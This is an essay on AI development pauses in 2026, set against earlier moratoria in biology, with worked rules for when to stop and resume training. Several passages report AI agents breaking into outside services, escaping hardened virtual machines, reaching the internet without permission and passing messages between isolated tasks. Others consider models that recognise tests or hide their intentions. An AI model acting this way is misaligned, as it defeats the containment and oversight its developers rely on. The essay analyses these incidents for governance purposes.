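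The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and others. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), said that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk of each experiment. It set out four levels of containment.

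| Level | Experiments it was for | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the host more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | Work that could well produce a harmful organism, such as putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure below that of the surroundings, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
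| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, hosts tested to confirm that they cannot spread |

Some experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved. They also told researchers who relied on weakened bacteria to test rigorously whether the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory.

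The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the conference's approach into guidelines in 1976. Any institution that conducts such research with NIH support must follow them as "a term and condition of award", according to NIH's summary of proposed changes (2026). The moratorium had depended on goodwill, whereas institutions that break the guidelines risk losing their grants. The guidelines have outlasted most of the fears that prompted them, and NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that covers all biohazards and eases the rules for low-risk work.

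Asilomar has become a favourite precedent in AI, and the researchers who wrote the Asilomar AI Principles met there too. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, introduced a case study by Katja Grace on whether the usual story of scientific foresight is true and what lessons it might hold for AI.

Critics have complained that the Asilomar conference was narrow and that the scientists whose research was under discussion ran it themselves. The organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Most participants had a professional interest in resuming the research. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, making public policy in private.

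Berg later replied that the conference had little time, and that human genetic engineering was still speculative while the safety question was urgent. The narrow agenda probably helped, since the same people were unlikely to agree within a few days on both laboratory equipment and the future of human heredity. But Berg's reply does not address Kennedy's complaint about who decided. Knowing which experiments need an air lock gives specialists no special authority to say how much risk their neighbours should accept. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

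### Altered influenza viruses, 2012–26

By late 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily between ferrets, which researchers use to estimate how flu might spread among people. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that US government agencies promised to abide by the pause. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch study, acknowledged that he and his colleagues had worried that a government might stop the work. CIDRAP's director, Michael Osterholm, praised the pause but thought 60 days was too short to develop an international plan.

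In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended continuing the pause on H5N1 transmission research until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety conditions, but set no end date. By October, the leading researchers had lost patience. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (2012), Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka called it unreasonable to wait until every country had decided. Those that had decided disagreed. Canada required the highest level of containment for viruses that could spread efficiently between people, while advisers to the Dutch government accepted an enhanced version of the level below for Fouchier's laboratory.

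In January 2013, a year after the pause began, the researchers declared it over. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the aims of the pause "have been met in some countries" and were nearly met in others. The people who wanted to resume the work had themselves judged whether it was safe, which is what Kennedy had complained about in 1975.

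The US government imposed the next pause on 17 October 2014, when it stopped funding new "gain-of-function" research, in this case experiments meant to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists to halt experiments already under way, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* (2014).

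This pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause more than three years later, in December 2017, when a new framework for reviewing risky proposals replaced it. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told reporters the agency had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause.

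A third stop began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until they had a new policy. New restrictions were due within a few months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without them. The policy appeared in July 2026.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Researchers or institutions that break the rules may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy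 does not yet bind privately funded research, and it does not ban purely computational work unless foreign entities of concern are involved.

Even people who wanted tighter control find the line unclear. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of such experiments, as saying the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. It also reports that 40 projects the government paused in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the pause was to continue until agencies issued guidance, due by mid-November, and set up the review body. A vague rule can therefore delay relatively safe work for more than a year without settling which work is dangerous.

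### Heritable gene editing since 2015

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on. It became practical after biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organising committee called any clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Research on embryos could continue, but nobody was to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

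The statement set a clear limit but was not binding. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists later acknowledged they had known about his plans. Some had advised him against going ahead, but none had warned the public.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited human embryo can face up to seven years in prison. In the United States, Congress had already used its annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for trials involving edited embryos.

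In *Nature* in March 2019, Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists proposed a firmer restriction, under which every country would forbid clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted others. Governments did not adopt the plan, but the restraint has continued. A third international summit in 2023 said heritable editing remained unacceptable at that time.

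The violation in Shenzhen did not destroy the norm, partly because it gave other scientists no reason to do the same. In 1939, by contrast, the French publication left the Americans with little to protect by staying silent. Fertility clinics that obeyed the rule after the Shenzhen announcement lost nothing to competitors, but that may change, because at least two American start-ups have announced plans since 2025 to work on embryo editing.

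### The 2023 letter on AI

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The signatories cited society's earlier restraint over human cloning, heritable gene editing and gain-of-function research as evidence that a pause was possible.

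No leading developer stopped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

The 1974 letter came from people who were giving up their own experiments. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, signed it. In 2023 most signatories were asking others to stop, and no major developer had offered to go first. Their letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", so a company could not have known exactly which training runs to cancel.

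### How the cases compare

The table sets the four scientific cases beside frontier AI.

| Case | Number of actors | Commercial stakes | Visibility of violations | Clarity of the line | Control over funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | A few laboratories, then a few journal editors | Small, though the French hoped for nuclear power | High, because a violation was a published paper | Fairly clear, but the Berkeley authors missed it | Not used |
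| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | A small number of laboratories | No product yet | Low in the laboratory, high on publication | Clear: two types of experiment | Strong in the US from 1976, through NIH |
| Influenza, 2012–26 | A small field: 39 signatories | Small | Low in the laboratory, high on publication | Clear in 2012, disputed in 2026 | Strong over US public money, weak elsewhere |
| Gene editing, since 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Small in 2018, now growing | Low until someone announces a birth | Very clear: no pregnancies | Weak, because private money is enough |
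| Frontier AI | A few companies in a few countries | Very large | Low, because training happens inside companies | Poor for capability, better for computing power | Mostly private |

The small number of developers is the most encouraging similarity, but it is not enough. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the decisive experiment, and they still failed to agree. The French cared a great deal about who was asking. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace, which is more like a request from Fermi, who never wrote to Paris, than like Szilard's letter. Even so, a promise by American companies does not bind a foreign state, whereas an arms control treaty would.

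The largest difference between the recombinant DNA moratorium and a pause in AI development is commercial. Berg and his co-organisers wrote in 1975 that their techniques had no practical application yet. A biologist who waited seven months therefore lost some time and perhaps a discovery, whereas a frontier AI developer may lose customers and investors to a rival. The closest parallel is the French fear of losing funding for nuclear power, and the appeal for restraint failed in that case.

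Violations are also harder to see in AI. Academic scientists want credit for their discoveries, so most eventually reveal what they have done, but a company can profit for months from a model it uses only internally. Outsiders may notice the hardware and electricity that large training runs need, but they cannot tell from these what the company is training or what the model can do.

The line is harder to draw for AI than it was in 1974. A biologist knew before starting whether an experiment would put a toxin gene into a bacterium, whereas an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. The US policy on pathogens has a similar weakness, since it relies on researchers predicting the outcome of work they have not yet done. The limit of 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders–Casar bill avoids this problem because a company can calculate the figure in advance, but the amount of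 computing is only a rough guide to danger.

Asilomar's principle of matching containment to risk carries over better. Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its first safety framework on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. The organisers' advice to test a barrier before relying on it would also have helped in 2026, when Anthropic ran hacking tests in an environment it wrongly believed was offline. But AI developers have no equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because anyone with enough chips can run a stolen copy of a model. Unlike bacteria, AI agents can also look for a way out, as OpenAI's did.

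When a moratorium ends depends less on the technology than on how well its end is planned. Berg and colleagues asked for a meeting early the next year, and most of the work resumed after it. The influenza researchers set a limit of 60 days without a realistic plan for what had to happen in that time, and the pause lasted a year. The US government tied its 2014 pause to a policy that did not yet exist and took three years to write it. An AI pause that ends "when standards are ready" could last just as long unless someone has a deadline for writing them.

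Leverage through funding is the hardest feature to reproduce for AI. NIH could enforce its guidelines because university biologists needed its grants, but no public agency has similar leverage over the largest AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that even in biology, federal policy generally does not reach privately funded research, apart from rules on certain listed agents. Breit's committee may be a better model for AI because it worked through a few journal editors whom every American physicist needed. Frontier developers similarly depend on a few makers of advanced chips and, in many cases, on firms that rent out computing power.

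## Choosing what to hold back and for how long

The biologists of 1974 gave up two types of experiment and continued the rest of their work. A frontier AI developer has more options, from leaving one method unpublished to postponing its next model, and each option reduces a different risk.

| What the developer withholds | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves | Main cost | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
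| Publication of a method | Rivals or attackers copy a dangerous technique | The developer's own models advance as before | Less credit, less outside criticism | Barely: a secret result looks like no result |
| A dangerous line of research | A particular ability, such as designing pathogens | The ability may emerge from general training | Useful work nearby, such as vaccines | Barely |
| Public release | Misuse by customers | Accidents in testing and internal use, theft | Revenue | Yes |
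| Internal use | Damage by agents inside the company's own systems | Accidents during training, theft | Staff work more slowly | Not without access to the company |
| Use of the model to build the next one | Capability grows faster than people can check it | Every harm the model itself can do | Slower research | Not without access to the company |
| A whole training run | Everything the new model could have done | Existing models, and continuing progress in chips and methods | Weeks or months of lead | Partly: power use is visible, its purpose is not |

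Secrecy about methods does harm if it also covers safety work. Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once a developer publishes them, so a developer that stopped publishing altogether would withhold those techniques too. It would do better to sort papers by what a reader could do with them, as Breit's committee did with papers on fission.

Giving up a line of research works best when the dangerous ability takes special effort to produce. Hacking is a poor candidate for this approach because a model that can find software faults to repair them can also find them for an intruder.

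Customers notice when a company delays a release, and anyone can quickly check whether a model is on sale. In August 2026 Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were offering some models first to selected partners and slowing the release of others, but that neither company was stopping. A developer in that position keeps working with a model that few outsiders have examined. Limits on internal use and on research address more directly the danger that worried the companies in 2026, but outsiders can see almost no evidence of them. They can't tell, for example, whether a company ran a model all night on experiments for its successor.

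Postponing a whole training run is the broadest option, though it frees chips and staff for other work. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the chips taken from Astra went to other models. A condition on a training run should therefore specify what the developer may do with the freed capacity.

### OpenAI's pauses

Right after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also got into four other services, which the company did not name. OpenAI restored a limited and more secure way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

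OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs into the new, more secure environments first, so the pause mainly delayed work that makes models more capable.

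On 7 August, OpenAI announced a separate slowdown of its Astra model. This may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI still intended to release the model, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of the delay.

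OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure for only one part of the cost. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not charge customers for this. Over a year, the monitoring may well cost more than the two-week pause did, because it continues after training resumes.

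The dates of the pause are also unclear. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, reported that OpenAI did not reply when asked when the two weeks had begun. Without a start date, an outsider with satellite images or electricity records for OpenAI's data centres would not know which days to compare.

A second delay followed in September, when, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI held up the training of its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company had spent its earlier pause, only weeks before, on this kind of protection.

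This time OpenAI moved training to a rebuilt offline environment and had its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that the company had meant to isolate. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had by then resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The delay therefore lasted less than eight weeks. OpenAI had tested the barriers for weaknesses before relying on them, which was a better basis for ending the delay than a set date.

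### Anthropic's pauses and delays

In August, Anthropic told the press that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. About two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks because of its own incidents. A pause of that length must have begun before the August statement or very soon after it, but the public learned of it only around the start of September.

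Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and he thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The pseudonymous commentator Roon asked the companies to slow down before an incident next time, rather than after one.

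Anthropic's next delay fits Roon's request. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the time would go mainly into improving model weight security and alignment. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the models already on sale are unaffected.

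Anthropic announced three other steps in the same essay.

- It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports. Releases are to resume once the company has improved its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved.
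- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it from the start.

Parekh (2026), whose newsletter in *AI* gives the fullest summary of these steps, notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time, but until he does, Anthropic can drop any of them as easily as it dropped its earlier commitment to pause training. A board or government should not count on them to last.

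The delay is a real sacrifice if Amodei is right about how close the race is. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose almost half of its lead, and one six to twelve months ahead of a Chinese developer would lose between 12% and 23%.

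Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, because any lost revenue would come later, if customers left for a rival's better model.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would now use its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company was making other sacrifices as well, and a third expected an employee to speak out if the announcement were a cover story. The transfer of staff is the best evidence against the sceptics, because a company in an ordinary gap between training runs has no reason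 to take senior people off capability work.

### Other developers

As of early December 2026, no comparable delay was publicly known at Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) or any Chinese developer. Yet Axios reported in August that every major AI laboratory had disclosed recent cyber incidents. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the petition for a slower pace, and the heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had endorsed Amodei's September essay.

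These companies may have held something back without saying so. Anthropic's pause became public only after the fact, and a rival could have done the same without announcing it. But a pause that nobody knows about gives other developers no reason to slow down.

### Limits proposed for everyone

Amodei's November essay also outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles.

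- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside testers would test the models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait before the developer could use it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.
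- Beyond set levels of capability, developers could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Under such a law, the company would no longer decide alone how much to restrain itself. It would have to satisfy the rules earlier, since three of the principles apply before release. Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for how long any delay should last. Six weeks of good engineering could greatly reduce the danger if it comes mainly from careless testing and weak security, but will probably not be enough to find out how to align a far more capable model if nobody yet knows how.

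OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, usually a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

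Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of a limit that can move and has no number attached, but it is less fair to the rule about safeguards, which would be a real condition if someone fixed the thresholds and defined "sufficient". Perplexity could help with the thresholds because it is easy to measure, but it does not show whether a model can hack or deceive.

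### What a waiting period gains

Any ban on recursive self-improvement raises the problem of deciding how much of the research an AI system may do. Amodei points out that there is no natural dividing line, because companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as making calculations on their chips more efficient. A waiting period avoids this problem because it limits only which model may do the research and from what date.

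Häggström finds Anthropic's 14 days so inadequate that the offer "very nearly makes me speechless". He now thinks Amodei would slow the car in the fog only to 85 km/h. He supposes it takes six more generations of Claude to produce an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. If Anthropic delays each generation by 14 days, humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law, the total would be 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half.

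Häggström calls his assumptions optimistic. They include no progress at all during the wait, and in practice two things would shrink the gain. Testing may keep a new model out of research for some days anyway, and those days add nothing to the delay. Research also continues with the older model, perhaps almost as fast. A better estimate is

days gained = n × (w − t) × (1 − s)

Here n is the number of generations, w is the waiting period in days, and t is the number of days the new model would have spent in testing even without the rule. The speed of research with the older model, divided by its speed with the new one, is s. If t is as long as w, the rule gains no time. The table uses invented values for t and s to show how much they matter over six generations.

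| Waiting period | No overlap, research stops | 7 days overlap with testing, research stops | 7 days overlap, older model works at 80% of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 8 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 318 days | 64 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 498 days | 100 days |

A week of overlap cancels half of a 14-day wait but only about an eighth of a 60-day one. If testing takes two weeks, Anthropic's rule adds no time, while a 60-day rule would still add up to 276 days. Readers who want to know what the 14 days are worth could ask Anthropic how soon it began using its previous models for research.

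The older model's speed, s, matters even more, and it will change. When each new model is only slightly better at research than the last, waiting barely slows a developer and gains almost no time. When a new model doubles the speed of research, s falls to 50%, and the 60-day rule with a week's overlap gains 159 days instead of 64. The rule therefore has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is when its supporters want it to work.

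The wait also limits how quickly one generation can follow another, provided that developers build each model with the help of the last. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. At present training takes far longer than two weeks, so Anthropic's limit has little effect. It would begin to matter if models learned to design and train their successors within days, but even then 26 generations a year would be far too many for people to examine properly.

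The best reply to Häggström is that a small first step tests the mechanism. Amodei calls the 14 days "a first small step" and an experiment. Anthropic has to find out whether it can keep a model away from some of its researchers but not others, and settle who decides whether a project counts as safety work. Some projects are hard to classify, because better methods of scoring a model's answers, for example, can make it both safer and more capable. A government that wants to impose 60 or 90 days on every company would benefit from knowing how one company handled such cases, and legislators find it easier to require a practice that already exists.

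This is a good argument for starting small, but only if Anthropic publishes what it learns, including how much its research slowed. A trial that falls entirely within the normal testing period would show that the company can follow the rule, but not how much the rule slows research. The reply also does not answer Häggström's moral objection to waiting for rivals. He reads the essay as saying that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same.

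The wording leaves gaps as well. The 14 days begin when training ends, but developers alternate between training and testing, and an unfinished model may already be useful for research. A company could also split one large advance into several small ones and argue that none of them advances the frontier. If it sold the new model during the wait, rivals could use it to improve their own models before the company itself was allowed to. That is a reason to delay release for at least as long.

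### Whether progress returns in a jump

Häggström's sum also leaves out what AI researchers call overhang, progress that builds up during a pause and takes effect all at once when it ends. A developer that postpones a training run can still improve its methods and install more chips. When the run starts, it produces a better model than it would have on the original date.

If better methods double what a developer can get out of the same chips every six months, a training run delayed by six weeks gets about 17% more out of them than it would have on schedule, which makes up for part of the lost time. After a year's delay, it gets four times as much. A developer that used this whole gain at once would train a much more powerful model without having studied anything in between, and could end up with less warning of dangerous behaviour than if it had never stopped.

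Delaying releases can make AI progress more abrupt for the public. If a company withholds one model until it has trained the next, and then releases both, people outside the company face two advances at once. Security teams at hospitals and banks, for example, would have to prepare for both together, while the company's own staff would have had months to get used to the first.

The size of the jump depends on what else the developer holds back. Anthropic's transfer of staff to alignment reduces the jump, because those people are not improving the methods for the next training run. Smaller runs, like those OpenAI continued in August, offer another protection. If a developer resumes with small runs, makes each somewhat larger than the last and checks safety after each one, it can use its accumulated chips and methods without taking the whole jump at once. This takes longer than starting the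 largest run on the first day, and a developer that has just given up six weeks of its lead will be tempted to skip the smaller runs.

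## Writing the rule for stopping and resuming

A developer can remove some of that temptation by writing its rule before anyone knows which model the rule will delay or how close the nearest rival will be. OpenAI had no complete rule of this kind when it paused in the summer of 2026.

### The parts of a rule

A usable rule needs a trigger, which is the measured result or event that brings a condition into force. It also needs a threshold, a margin for error, an action, a decision-maker, a deadline and a test for resuming. The table shows a draft of such a rule for hacking, with invented numbers.

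| Part | Sample rule | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The number of simulated company networks, out of 50, that the model takes over without human help. An outside evaluator builds new networks for each test and switches off the model's safeguards. | The model is good at something the networks leave out, such as attacking power stations. |
| Threshold | The company treats a model as dangerous if it would succeed on 20% of such networks. | Nobody knows that the danger begins at 20%, and the company may have chosen a figure its next model will not reach. |
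| Margin for error | The rule takes effect at 6 successes out of 50. The evaluator repeats the test every four weeks during training. | The model improves so fast that it passes the danger level between two tests. |
| Action | The company stops training the model and keeps existing copies offline. It may not give the freed chips to an equally capable model. Safety tests continue. | Staff describe ordinary capability work as safety testing. |
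| Who decides | The evaluator announces the result and the head of security orders the stop. Only the board can overrule it, with published reasons. | The evaluator goes easy on a company that pays its fees. |
| Time allowed | 24 hours after the result. If nobody has acted by then, the stop begins automatically. | The company postpones the test or disputes the score, so the clock never starts. |
| Resuming | The evaluator confirms that the model failed to escape in two weeks of attempts, and that monitoring caught 95% of planted attacks. The board then approves the restart. | The model behaves well because it recognises the test, or the bar proves too high and the company rewrites the rule. |

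The margin is necessary because 50 networks are a small sample. If the rule took effect only at 10 successes, a dangerous model that would succeed on 20% of all such networks would pass 44% of the time by luck. With the threshold at 6, it would pass about 5% of the time. But the lower threshold causes more false alarms. A weaker model that succeeds on only 10% of networks would trigger the rule in 38% of tests.

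A larger test reduces both errors. With 200 networks and the line at 31 successes, the dangerous model passes about 4% of the time and the weaker one causes a false alarm about 1% of the time. A company that finds false alarms too expensive can therefore pay for more testing before it asks for a higher threshold.

The margin also has to cover what a model learns between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company set its warning line far enough below the danger line to allow for that much growth.

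The test for resuming is the hardest part to write. In a comment on Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. This is truer of some dangers than others. Engineers can attack a barrier for two weeks and learn something about its strength, as OpenAI did before it resumed training in the autumn. No comparable test shows that a model will behave well once it is capable enough to hide its intentions. A developer that stops because it worries about the model's behavior may have to resume under tighter limits on what the model can reach, or stay stopped for much longer than it planned.

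### Computation, speed and incidents as triggers

The sample rule uses tested capability. A developer or legislator could choose three other triggers.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Easy to calculate | A poor guide to ability, and getting worse |
| Tested capability | During and after training | Closest to the danger itself | Tests miss abilities and go out of date |
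| Speed of progress | Months after the change | Can reveal a change that no single test covers | The result depends on the measure and the starting date |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Real behaviour, not a simulation | Late, and only useful if someone looks |

Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the computation used to train them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold. A rule that relied on it alone would have missed them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the threshold had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

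"Most" allows exceptions. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably did, since Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶. The same page reports that about half of the notable models in the database it uses, including many of the newest, have no figure, so an outsider often couldn't tell whether a company had crossed the threshold.

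Anthropic wants a lower threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments published in June 2026, would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes it trains more efficiently. The proposal therefore does well when judged by whether it burdens its proposer.

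A threshold based on computation will go out of date. If better methods halve the computation a given ability requires every six months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 20 months. Companies can also improve a model without a larger pretraining run. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws were relying on pretraining scale just as developers turned to models that reason for longer before they answer. Computation is still useful for deciding which companies must run tests, but it is a weak basis for deciding when they must stop.

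A trigger based on speed would respond to recursive self-improvement more directly. AP (2026) summed up METR's November estimate for Anthropic as a doubling within a year. After that estimate, an obvious rule would be "pause if progress doubles". This rule needs an agreed measure of progress and a start date.

One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the index puts the results of many tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that have no tests in common. Anthropic calculates its own version. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, shows how much the measured acceleration depends on the starting date chosen for the faster period. If that period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of progress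 rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins with Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Although the models are the same, the rule would stop Anthropic only under the second calculation.

The choice of measure also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, so a company whose stopping rule used the fourth could have continued its research.

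Even a clear acceleration can have several causes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's jump, which came with the first reasoning models. Anthropic's may be the same change arriving later rather than a sign that Claude is speeding up its own development. If so, a pause meant to interrupt self-improvement would target the wrong cause, but a company whose safety staff could no longer keep up would still have a reason to slow down.

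Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

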